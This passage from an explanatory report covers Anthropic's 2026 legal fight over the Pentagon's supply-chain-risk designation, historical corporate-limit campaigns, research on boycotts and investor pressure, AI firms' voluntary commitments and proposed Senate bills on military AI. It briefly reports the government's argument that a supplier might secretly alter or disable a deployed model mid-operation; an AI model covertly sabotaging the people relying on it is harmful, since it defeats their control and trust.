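The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. Hegseth made one decision on one day, based on one memo. Lin found that he made it to silence a critic, while Katsas found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. Part of the difference is that the posts Lin relied on most were about the federal ban and the boycott, which the Washington case did not cover. But the government had told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would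 not have removed the Pentagon's worry, which is in tension with Katsas's finding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing to sign.

Henderson would have read the 2018 law much as Lin read the older one. Because "manipulate" appears near words such as "sabotage", she took it to mean deliberate and deceptive acts, not the honest enforcement of a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's definitions do seem broad. Under them, a mapping company that enforced a cap on users by blocking extra logins would also be controlling its product to deny a function. The defence secretary would still have to call this a national security risk, but the majority gave him wide deference on that judgment.

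Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force until the full court acts. The government's appeal against Lin's March order has been on hold pending the result in Washington.

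### Who stood up for Anthropic

Supporters of Anthropic filed 15 briefs with the D.C. Circuit, and Thayer filed the only one supporting the government. Krumins lists the filings, 12 of which arrived within nine days of the lawsuit. Anthropic's supporters included groups and people who rarely agree, among them the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, Catholic moral theologians and ethicists, the Faith Family Technology Network, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities.

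No rival AI developer filed in its own name in Washington. OpenAI had publicly opposed the designation, but its employees went further by signing a legal argument for a competitor. Supporting Anthropic in court did not require endorsing its limits. The trade associations complained to Lin that their members faced cancelled contracts and had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude. A company with no limits of its own could share that objection to how the government behaved.

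The briefs had a small effect in California. To win a retaliation claim, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that the punishment would frighten an ordinary person out of speaking. Lin cited the trade associations and a brief from 38 employees of AI companies, who said the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology. But the government had not disputed that part of the claim, so the briefs reinforced a point Anthropic was already winning. The government did dispute its motive, and on that question Lin relied on the officials' own words and the timing.

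In Washington, the support changed neither of the panel's decisions. The judges had a dozen briefs when they refused to suspend the designation in April. In September, the majority held that a company's reasons for refusing to build autonomous weapons do not matter. That made much of the support irrelevant, including the views of theologians, who are well qualified to judge whether such reasons are good.

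The briefs may matter more in the rehearing, because Anthropic has to persuade the full court that the case raises questions of exceptional importance. Briefs from 149 former judges and several former military leaders are useful evidence of that.

Several investors with social or religious aims joined a brief for Anthropic, including the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which also supports the sisters' proposals at Palantir and Microsoft. These investors usually ask companies to study their conduct, but here they defended a company that had already set limits. The appeals court's opinion lists them as "Values-Led Investors", which does not mean that they owned Anthropic's stock. Anthropic's own investors told the company they were worried about the designation. Lin's ruling mentions their concern but no demand that the company give in.

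Customers reacted according to how much they depended on the government. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, afraid or confused about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Consumers had less to fear from Hegseth, and some boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal.

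### What it cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year, so most of the threatened loss came from Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's order to other agencies.

The actual losses seem to have been far smaller. The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing to argue that the company had suffered no real harm. Lin gave the reports little weight because her March injunction had already suspended the measures. National Review reported that the administration was complying with the injunction and letting employees and contractors keep using Claude.

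Nobody can know what a full year of the boycott would have done, because the injunction came less than four weeks after the orders, when many contractors were still reviewing their use of Claude. Lin's court probably protected Anthropic's income more than all its supporters combined, by stopping the part of the punishment that the government could not defend. A smaller company with most of its sales in defence would have lost most of its business to the designation that survived.

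Anthropic kept negotiating after the designation but did not give up either limit, and after losing in September it sought a rehearing. The government remained interested in its products. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it that month.

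### Why Anthropic did not give in

Anthropic could refuse more easily because it had money and was defending only two points, having already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military use. But Google had far more money and was asked for the same thing, which suggests that how a company is set up and who runs it may also matter.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware and most other American states allow. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the business affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Turning down a profitable contract for that reason is clearly consistent with a director's duties.

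Public benefit corporation status adds only limited protection, because directors of ordinary American companies also have wide discretion to refuse business, as Google did in 2018 and Microsoft did with part of its Israeli work. The status also lets directors keep a red line without requiring them to. OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the company agreed to "all lawful purposes" terms four months later.

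The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its special class of shares lets it choose a growing number of the directors, and eventually most of them. The trustees' influence comes from choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, and not from approving contracts. Investors who wanted a more compliant chief executive would therefore have trouble getting him replaced.

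The trust was a defence against shareholders, but the pressure in 2026 came from a customer. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Lin's detailed account of the dispute describes no role for the trust. It may have steadied the board in private, but that is a guess.

Conviction explains the refusal better. Amodei conducted the negotiation himself, had written about these dangers before it began, and told the Pentagon early on that it could find another supplier. The company's chief science officer told Lin that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But conviction belongs to particular people, who can leave or change their minds. The lawsuits have helped a little, because Anthropic has told two courts that the limits are essential to it and would find it embarrassing to sign them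 away.

### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The buyers knew about the Pentagon dispute, which had been in the news since January, so they have little basis for complaining that the red lines surprised them. The money also makes Anthropic less dependent on any one customer.

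A company selling shares must publish a prospectus that describes its business and risks. In *Anthropic's prospectus*, written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) said the document reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight, and he found this troubling for modern warfare. Investors can sue over serious omissions, so a company has a self-interested reason to describe its products' failings fully, and such warnings are not necessarily a confession.

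Anthropic's warning to shareholders that safeguards can fail is still relevant to its limit on autonomous weapons, because the company has always argued against such weapons on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable. If it agreed to them without much better models, critics and shareholders could quote the warning back to it. But Overton's reading also raises a difficulty for the company. If human oversight is itself unreliable, then keeping a human in the decision, which is all the limit requires, protects people less than it appears to.

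The prospectus gives much less support to the surveillance limit. Amodei objected to that use on principle, and a warning about unreliable models gives the company no reason to refuse once the models become reliable.

Listing also lets smaller shareholders sue Anthropic over its public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders must normally own 2% of a benefit corporation to enforce its duty to balance its interests, which would take $35 billion of Anthropic stock at the first day's valuation. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, so a small church pension fund could now sue if the directors abandoned the limits purely for money. The fund would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, and Anthropic's stated purpose does not mention weapons or surveillance. But the suit would still make the directors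 explain their decision.

Shareholders can also file proposals. If the SEC keeps its present rule, someone who bought $25,000 of stock at the listing could file one from November 2027. They could ask Anthropic to report on how it enforces its limits in classified systems, a request it would struggle to answer. An investor who thinks the limits are unpatriotic or bad for business could just as easily ask what the limits have cost the company.

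The most immediate change may be that any future punishment will affect the share price within minutes. In February Anthropic could deal with Trump's post in private while its lawyers prepared a case. A listed company's directors would face the same decision while watching their shareholders, and many of their employees, lose money. The founders' conviction has survived one confrontation with the government, but it has not yet been tested under those conditions.

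### How well the two limits lasted

The wording of both limits stayed in Anthropic's terms for national security customers throughout the negotiation, although many of the restrictions around them were removed.

Enforcement is harder to judge. Anthropic refused to sign a contract without the limits and accepted the loss of a customer, which is more than any rival did. But it never caught the Pentagon breaking the limits, and could not have seen a violation. The closest test was the executive's comment to a software vendor, which Michael held against the company. Press reports in the court record connect the comment to Palantir and to the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and nothing in the record shows that it tried to stop the use.

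Then the war with Iran began, and press reports said the Pentagon used Claude against Iran. The reports are plausible. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the April court order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It had also given itself up to six months to remove the model. The government's early argument, that Anthropic might disable its software in the middle of a campaign, makes little sense unless the military was relying on that software. The military confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools", without naming a supplier, and said that humans made the final decisions.

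If that is accurate, the use would not have broken either limit. Neither covers surveillance abroad, and a weapon is not fully autonomous if a human approves every strike. The reports are better evidence of how little the two limits cover than of whether they held. People who admired Anthropic's refusal in February may have assumed that it kept Claude out of wars, but the company never promised that.

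The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. OpenAI signed on the day Hegseth announced the designation, and Google and the other large suppliers had accepted the Pentagon's terms by early May. By September, most of the classified work had moved. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power", and he was largely right.

It is unknown whether the two forbidden uses moved with the rest of the work. Anthropic's refusal may have made the surveillance use slightly less likely at OpenAI, its main rival. OpenAI's staff and customers could compare its first contract with what Anthropic had turned down, and OpenAI soon obtained its firmer clause. An agency that found that clause inconvenient might still turn to Google, whose reported terms are weaker.

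The punishment has probably done more to discourage new limits than to weaken Anthropic's. A company considering one now knows that the Pentagon can exclude it without showing that the company had any bad intent, and that the injunction protecting Anthropic's other sales does not cover that exclusion. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic cited this danger to other American companies in asking for a rehearing. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company with such limits, but it would need evidence of something like sabotage to label that company a security risk.

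## What earlier campaigns and research show about lasting concessions

Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military's service little more than a year ago, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more recent, so it is too early to know whether either limit will last. Older disputes have had time to finish, including American campaigns in the 1960s and 1970s to stop Polaroid from selling identity photographs to South Africa and Dow Chemical from selling napalm for use on people. Researchers have since measured how often companies give in to boycotts and investors, and how well AI companies keep their voluntary promises.

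### Polaroid and the passbooks

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white rule, every Black South African had to carry a passbook or face imprisonment. The government used Polaroid's ID-2, an instant ID photo system, to make the passbooks. *Polaroid Fires Workers*, an activist account from the time by Science for the People, puts their number at 15 million.

In October 1970, Black employees in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led by chemist Caroline Hunter and photographer Ken Williams, began a campaign against Polaroid's sales in South Africa. In a statement of 2 November, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970) argued that nobody could begin to address racism at Polaroid until the company stopped supporting apartheid.

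Polaroid said it would not sell the ID-2 system to the South African government, and it sent four men to investigate Frank & Hirsch, its distributor there. Boston Art Review reports that this led to the "Polaroid Experiment", a one-year scheme to improve pay and conditions for the distributor's Black workers. Polaroid announced it in full-page ads in major daily newspapers and 20 Black weeklies. The movement had demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa altogether, so it kept campaigning, and Hunter called for a boycott at the United Nations in 1971. Polaroid fired her. Williams had already lost his job, although the company said he had resigned.

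Activists noticed at once that Polaroid had promised not to sell to the South African government but was still supplying its distributor, Frank & Hirsch. Science for the People called the promise a ruse for that reason. In 1977 the public learned that Frank & Hirsch was selling film to the government for passbooks, against Polaroid's policy. Polaroid then dropped the distributor and ended all direct sales to South Africa, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*.

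Polaroid's promise stayed in place on paper for six or seven years, but for at least part of that time its film still reached the passbook offices. Nobody has established when the secret sales began. Polaroid's investigators had looked into how customers used its products, but a single inspection could not show what the distributor would sell later. Polaroid eventually withdrew, as the workers had asked, because its narrower promise had failed in public. Its departure ended its own part in the pass system, but South Africa went on requiring passes until 1986.

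### Dow Chemical and napalm

An outside civil rights group, the Medical Committee for Human Rights, tried to restrict the use of napalm, a thickened petrol that Dow Chemical made and American forces were dropping in Vietnam. The committee had received five Dow shares as a gift. In March 1968 its chairman, Quentin Young, asked Dow to let shareholders vote on a rule that it would sell napalm only to buyers who gave "reasonable assurance" that they would not use it on human beings.

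Dow answered that its managers decided which customers to sell to and on what conditions, as part of the company's ordinary business. In response, the committee replaced its proposed limit on one use of napalm with a ban on making it at all, reasoning that owners may at least choose what their company produces. Dow also argued that the government could order it to make napalm under the Defense Production Act, the law the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. The committee replied that the Act applies to every company's decisions anyway.

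The SEC sided with Dow in 1969, and the committee went to court. In the D.C. Circuit's *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970), Judge Edward Tamm sent the case back to the agency. He noted that Dow's managers had repeatedly said they kept making napalm despite business considerations, because they thought it morally and politically right. He wrote that managers need freedom in daily business but have no right to use a corporation to pursue their own "political or moral predilections" while shielding those decisions from shareholders.

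Tamm's reasoning helps campaigners only when managers disagree with them. Anthropic's leaders also accepted a commercial loss for moral reasons, so a shareholder who dislikes their red lines could use the same argument to demand a vote on them.

In January 1971 the committee filed again, and this time Dow put the proposed napalm ban to a vote. Less than 3% of the voting shareholders supported it in May, so Dow could exclude the proposal for the next three years. The Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot in January 1972 (ruling on FindLaw). Justice William Douglas dissented, noting that Dow still claimed the right to refuse such proposals. The vote could not have changed much by then, because Dow had stopped making napalm in 1969, when another company won the contract.

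The committee never got its limit, and the Supreme Court's decision wiped out the appeals court's judgment. But the dispute over whether shareholders may vote on the ethics of a product continued. In 1976 the SEC said that companies could not exclude a proposal as ordinary business if it raised a significant policy issue, and for decades that interpretation helped religious investors get their proposals to a vote. The campaign's lasting result was a procedure, which the SEC's plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 now threatens.

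### General Motors and the Sullivan Principles

In May 1971, the same month that Dow's investors voted, the Episcopal Church proposed at General Motors' annual meeting that the company close its operations in South Africa. This was the start of organised religious shareholder activism in the United States. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, the coalition that later joined a brief for Anthropic, dates its founding to that year. The church's proposal won little more than 1% of the vote, but Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who had just become the company's first Black board member, spoke for it against the rest of the board.

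Sullivan stayed on the board and tried to change how American companies behaved in South Africa. In March 1977 he published a code that became known as the Sullivan Principles. Companies that signed promised to:

- end segregation in their workplaces
- employ people fairly
- pay equally for equal work
- train Black and other non-white workers for better jobs
- promote more of them into management
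- improve housing, schooling and health outside work

Twelve large companies signed at first, and more than 100 did later. The consultancy Arthur D. Little graded their progress from the reports they submitted.

The Sullivan Principles were closer to a promise of due diligence than to a red line. A signatory could treat its own staff well and still sell to the police. Critics also complained that the code made it respectable for companies to stay in South Africa while apartheid remained the law. Sullivan came to share part of this view. In 1984 he widened the code to require companies to work against apartheid laws, and in 1985 he set a two-year deadline for apartheid to end. When it had not ended by June 1987, he called on American companies to leave and on the government to impose an embargo. He still thought the code had improved conditions for the workers it covered, but he gave up on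 it because those improvements had not brought down apartheid.

In October 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which banned new American investment in South Africa and the import of many of its goods. The Act required American employers with at least 25 workers there to follow a code much like Sullivan's. It also barred exports of computers to the South African military, the police and the agencies that controlled Black people's movements. This ban was close to what Polaroid had promised, but it applied to every American supplier, so a customer refused by one could not go to another. They could still buy from foreign suppliers. President George H. W. Bush lifted most of the sanctions in 1991 after finding that South Africa had met the Act's conditions for ending them.

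General Motors announced its departure from South Africa in the same month the Act passed, fifteen years after the church's proposal. It had been losing money there, so it is hard to say how much the law or the campaign contributed to the decision. It sold the business to local managers, who kept building cars under licence.

### When companies give in to boycotts

Single cases can't show how often pressure works, because people remember the dramatic ones. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, analysed American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 to find which features of a boycott and its target predicted a concession. Heavy press coverage made a concession more likely, especially if the company's reputation had recently declined.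 In a later talk, *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (King, 2021), he said that 25% of boycotts with national coverage succeeded.

Boycotts usually work by threatening a company's image, not by reducing its sales. King explained in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that many people who denounce a company keep buying from it, and others were never its customers. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), he found that demonstrations, celebrity supporters and well-organised sponsors brought a boycott more press coverage but had no effect on the target's share price. Large companies were more vulnerable to both press coverage and share-price losses, and companies with high reputations attracted more coverage. This may explain why protesters chose Dow. Its lawyer complained that they had singled it out even though it had not been among the Pentagon's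 100 largest contractors in the latest year.

A 25% success rate probably overstates what a typical campaign can expect, since most boycotts never reach a national newspaper. The rate also doesn't measure whether concessions last. One success in King's data was Toyota's withdrawal of an advertisement after a boycott led by Jesse Jackson. Viewers could see that the advertisement was gone, and Toyota had no reason to bring it back. A promise not to supply a certain customer, by contrast, has to be kept for years, mostly where the public can't see. King could reasonably have counted Polaroid's promise as a concession if his data had gone back to 1970.

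Companies also offer protesters other things instead of what they want. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) found that companies publicise more of their good works after a boycott. The Polaroid Experiment fits this pattern, because it gave the distributor's workers better pay while their government kept its passbooks. King has also suggested that the growing number of boycotts may weaken each one, in which case it would make sense for a company to wait until attention moves on. One DeepMind researcher suspected Google of doing this after its Pentagon deal.

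### Talking to managers, filing proposals and selling shares

Investors can speak to a company in private, and the best evidence on how well this works comes from one large institution that kept good records. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studies 2,152 attempts by that investor to change the conduct of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The company made the change in 18% of attempts overall, 24% of those on corporate governance and 13% of those on environmental and social matters. Success took about a year and a half on average. Environmental and social requests were more likely to succeed when the company worried about its reputation, could afford the change, and faced other investors or groups making the same request.

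Shares of the companies that gave way rose about 7% more than those of similar-sized companies over the year after the first contact, while shares of those that refused did not move unusually. The changes may not have caused the gain, because an investor may succeed most easily with companies that were already improving. Still, the result weakens the claim that investors with social aims generally harm the companies they approach. A big institution with a skilled staff could get meetings that a congregation with the minimum holding cannot, so 13% may be too high for smaller investors.

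*Investor activism, managerial responsiveness, and corporate social performance* (David, Bloom and Hillman, 2007) reports that companies' social performance fell after shareholders filed public proposals. The researchers infer that managers resisted the pressure with resources that might otherwise have gone into better conduct. Managers were more willing to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim, but social performance was lower after settlements too.

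That suggests a settlement isn't necessarily a win, although the explanation is only an inference. Shareholders may target companies whose conduct is already getting worse and would have declined anyway. The results also don't contradict those of Dimson and his colleagues, who studied one investor's approaches to companies, most of them outside the proxy ballot.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses an economic model to examine whether socially minded investors do more good by selling shares or by voting. Suppose a change would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100, so she would vote for the change if she cared even slightly about the harm. The vote passes if most investors do. If she sells instead, someone who doesn't care can buy the shares at a small discount, and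 the company has little reason to change. Selling achieves the best result only if nearly everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, votes fail and selling is more effective, though usually not enough.

The model assumes that a majority vote is binding. But shareholder proposals on social issues at American companies are only advisory, and at Palantir the founders' votes decide the result. By the model's reasoning, voting there loses most of its advantage over selling. This makes ABP's decision to sell its Palantir shares look more sensible, even if it changed nothing at the company.

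### How AI companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as safety testing, security and research on social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence through the end of 2024 that each of 16 signatories had kept its promises. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

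A zero could mean that a company had broken its promise or only that it had published nothing about it, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct. Two of its findings are still relevant to usage red lines. Fifteen of the 16 companies published a list of inappropriate uses for their models, but only Google and the smaller developer Inflection published enough to show that they had given the teams responsible for preventing misuse real resources or authority. Outsiders can usually read a company's rules for customers, but they rarely get evidence that anyone at the company can enforce them.

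Later promises had similar problems. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks from their models. By November 2025 eight of them had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was often difficult to tell whether a company had kept them.

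*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies had published some explanation for most of the revisions, but a reader could not fully identify 64% of the changes in those revisions from the explanation. That share was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure from a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

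The 75% figure alone gives too gloomy an impression, because the companies also added 173 new commitments. With those included, additions and improvements slightly outnumber losses. Zhu relied on Claude models for most of the classification, and nobody independently checked his judgements. The frameworks also cover catastrophic risks, not ordinary customers' conduct. Still, his findings match how quietly OpenAI and Amazon changed their usage rules.

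### What carries over to AI suppliers

King's findings on publicity fit the AI cases fairly well. OpenAI, which has a famous consumer product, obtained a firmer surveillance clause within days of a boycott and heavy press coverage. Google made its Pentagon agreement quietly and has kept the same terms. Palantir sells mainly to governments and other organisations, so it has no large consumer base to lose. Three companies are too few to confirm King's explanation, though, and OpenAI's staff were also pressing for a firmer clause.

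The risk of losing recruits also applies to AI companies. Young told Dow in 1968 that napalm was making it harder to recruit "highly intelligent, well-motivated, young college men". Alphabet's investors now worry about students who refuse to work for Google. AI companies depend more than Dow did on a small number of researchers, so this risk should matter more to them, but it did not stop Google in 2026.

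Polaroid's case shows that a limit binding only the direct buyer can fail when a distributor has other customers. The lesson applies to AI companies, which sell through contractors for the same practical reasons that Polaroid used Frank & Hirsch. In both cases, the supplier can write its limit into the distributor's contract and require records of who receives the product. Polaroid could have inspected film deliveries, but a contractor running a model on a classified network may not be free to show anyone the equivalent records.

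Secrecy is the biggest difference from the older cases. Millions of people carried passbooks with photographs in them, and newspapers printed pictures of napalm's victims. Most of the companies in the boycott studies sold to the public, where customers and journalists could see the disputed conduct. Someone whose movements an AI model has analysed will probably never find out. Outsiders who win a concession on classified work can therefore rarely check whether the company has kept it.

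Polaroid could also stop the use by stopping deliveries, because film runs out, but a model already installed on the customer's machines keeps working. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the US military's Central Command still relied on it during the strikes on Iran, according to press accounts collected in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*. Claude helped to identify targets inside Palantir's Maven platform and was too embedded in classified systems to remove at once. A supplier's objection is unlikely to get a model removed immediately if the president's order could not.

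The small number of suppliers could help or hurt efforts to make limits last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's 2025 awards for advanced AI went to four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If all four had refused a use, the Pentagon would have had few equally good alternatives. Polaroid could put a customer in that position on its own, because it had almost the whole instant-photography market until Kodak entered in 1976. But the Pentagon needed only one of its four suppliers to accept, and by May 2026 all but Anthropic had. The boycott studies offer little guidance on a customer that can punish refusal. A company facing a boycott weighs what it would lose by conceding against the damage to its image, while Anthropic had to consider exclusion from a whole market.

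The investor research is less useful for predicting what happens at companies whose founders control the vote, such as Palantir and Alphabet. A rising vote count might worry an ordinary board about re-election, but it doesn't threaten anyone at these two companies. Investors there have to persuade a handful of people, and neither the 18% success rate nor the voting model describes how likely they are to succeed. Reputation may still influence the founders, since they have to hire people and sell to other customers.

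## Turning company limits into law, and the case against company limits

People who try to make company limits last usually assume that companies should set them, but the Pentagon's leaders disagree. First Amendment Watch summarised Hegseth's position as requiring suppliers to allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful. One argument for his position concerns democracy and holds whether or not one trusts him.

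### Who should decide

Voters choose the president and Congress, who together decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove them if they decide badly. The public did not elect Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and cannot vote him out. If a handful of companies make the best models and each sets its own conditions, their executives decide part of the country's defence policy without answering to the public.

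Anthropic's two limits are a poor test of this argument because many people like them. A better test would be an AI company owner who opposed American help for Taiwan and would not let the military use his model to plan the island's defence. Anyone who thinks Anthropic had a right to refuse on grounds of conscience has to explain why this owner would not have the same right. Thayer complained that suppliers like Anthropic are unpredictable, but the democratic objection would be just as strong even if this owner announced his rule years in advance.

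The simplest reply is that any seller may decline a sale. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. On this view, Anthropic never had a veto, because the Pentagon could get the work done elsewhere, and within months it mostly had.

That answers the charge of a veto well, but it is awkward for anyone who wants company limits to protect people. A refusal is easiest to defend as an ordinary business decision when the customer can easily go elsewhere, but that is also when it achieves least. A joint refusal by all the leading suppliers would protect people better, but it would come much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained of.

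Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who signed the Catholic scholars' brief for Anthropic, argues that a maker keeps some responsibility for how people use its product. In Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, he compares Anthropic to a Catholic hospital whose federal contract would require it to prescribe contraceptives for birth control. He says the hospital should refuse, and so may Anthropic. But the hospital would be refusing to do something itself, while Anthropic wanted a say in how a customer used a product it had already delivered. The comparison also lends support to the objection to company limits, because many patients would see the hospital's refusal as imposing a private belief on a public service.

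The Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, the imam Yasir Qadhi and the rabbi Amichai Lau-Lavie belong to the Faith Family Technology Network, which also backed Anthropic in court. They pointed out in Deseret News that governments redefine the word "lawful" to suit themselves. In secret memos after the September 2001 attacks, the American government reinterpreted the law against torture to permit harsh interrogation, a position it later repudiated.

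Their example shows a gap in the Pentagon's case. The democratic argument supports limits that elected legislators debate and pass, but gives much less support to a department whose own lawyers decide, often in secret, what the law allows. The clergymen don't want companies to govern either, and support company limits until the law contains the same principles. They say they would side with the state against a company that violated those principles. They could agree on a statute with anyone who sincerely makes the democratic argument.

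### What the law leaves open

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, leaves the "appropriate" level of human judgment undefined and relies mainly on internal review. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that under the pre-2023 version, officials who wanted to develop such a weapon had to take it through a demanding senior review unless it was exempt, as cyber weapons were. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

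A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to ask Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The new version was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Publishing the text would not fully show how the Pentagon applies the directive to particular weapons. The Pentagon has said little about this, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

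On surveillance, the gap is in the statutes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location records from a phone company. Government agencies have taken the view that they can still buy similar records from a data broker, as any business can. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress therefore knew about the practice nearly two years before Amodei cited it as a reason for his limit.

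### The religious leaders' letter and the Senate bills

In April 2026, 20 religious leaders wrote to the senior members of both parties on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. They said the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", according to Axios. They also argued that the Pentagon's policy was ill-defined and that the secretary could change it at any time without Congress.

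Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had proposed her AI Guardrails Act in March, before the letter, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traces the later Senate provisions to the Anthropic dispute. The letter correctly identified the two faults that legislators would have to fix, and by June several other senators had bills meant to fix them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares those bills section by section.

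| Bill and sponsors | Main requirement | Where it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, tracking people in the United States, and autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment | The secretary may waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system makes no more errors than a human |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Audits and records for the riskiest uses, and no AI in nuclear targeting | The Pentagon may delay telling Congress about some uses |
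| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Commanders must understand a weapon and be able to supervise and stop it | Guarantees human responsibility "when appropriate given system design" |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Testing, certification and a required level of human judgment for each system | Exempts continuously supervised weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable", if Congress does not object |
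| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | A named commander answers for the use of force, and testers simulate the presence of civilians | One commander may answer for a whole class of engagements |

Slotkin's exception follows from one of Anthropic's arguments. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are unreliable, and Slotkin would let the secretary use such weapons once they err no more often than people do. The error rate would be irrelevant to someone who objects to delegating the decision at all, as the religious leaders do.

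Just Security finds five kinds of safeguard in these bills, but none protects a supplier that refuses a use. The bills would limit the Pentagon but would not change how the appeals court's decision affects a company that wants a stricter limit. Congress could protect such companies fairly easily by amending the 2018 supply-chain law, for instance by defining "manipulate" as Judge Henderson did, to mean deliberate and deceptive acts. The Pentagon could then still buy from another supplier. The White House memorandum takes the opposite approach, treating a supplier's ability to withhold a system as the problem.

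### The annual defence bill

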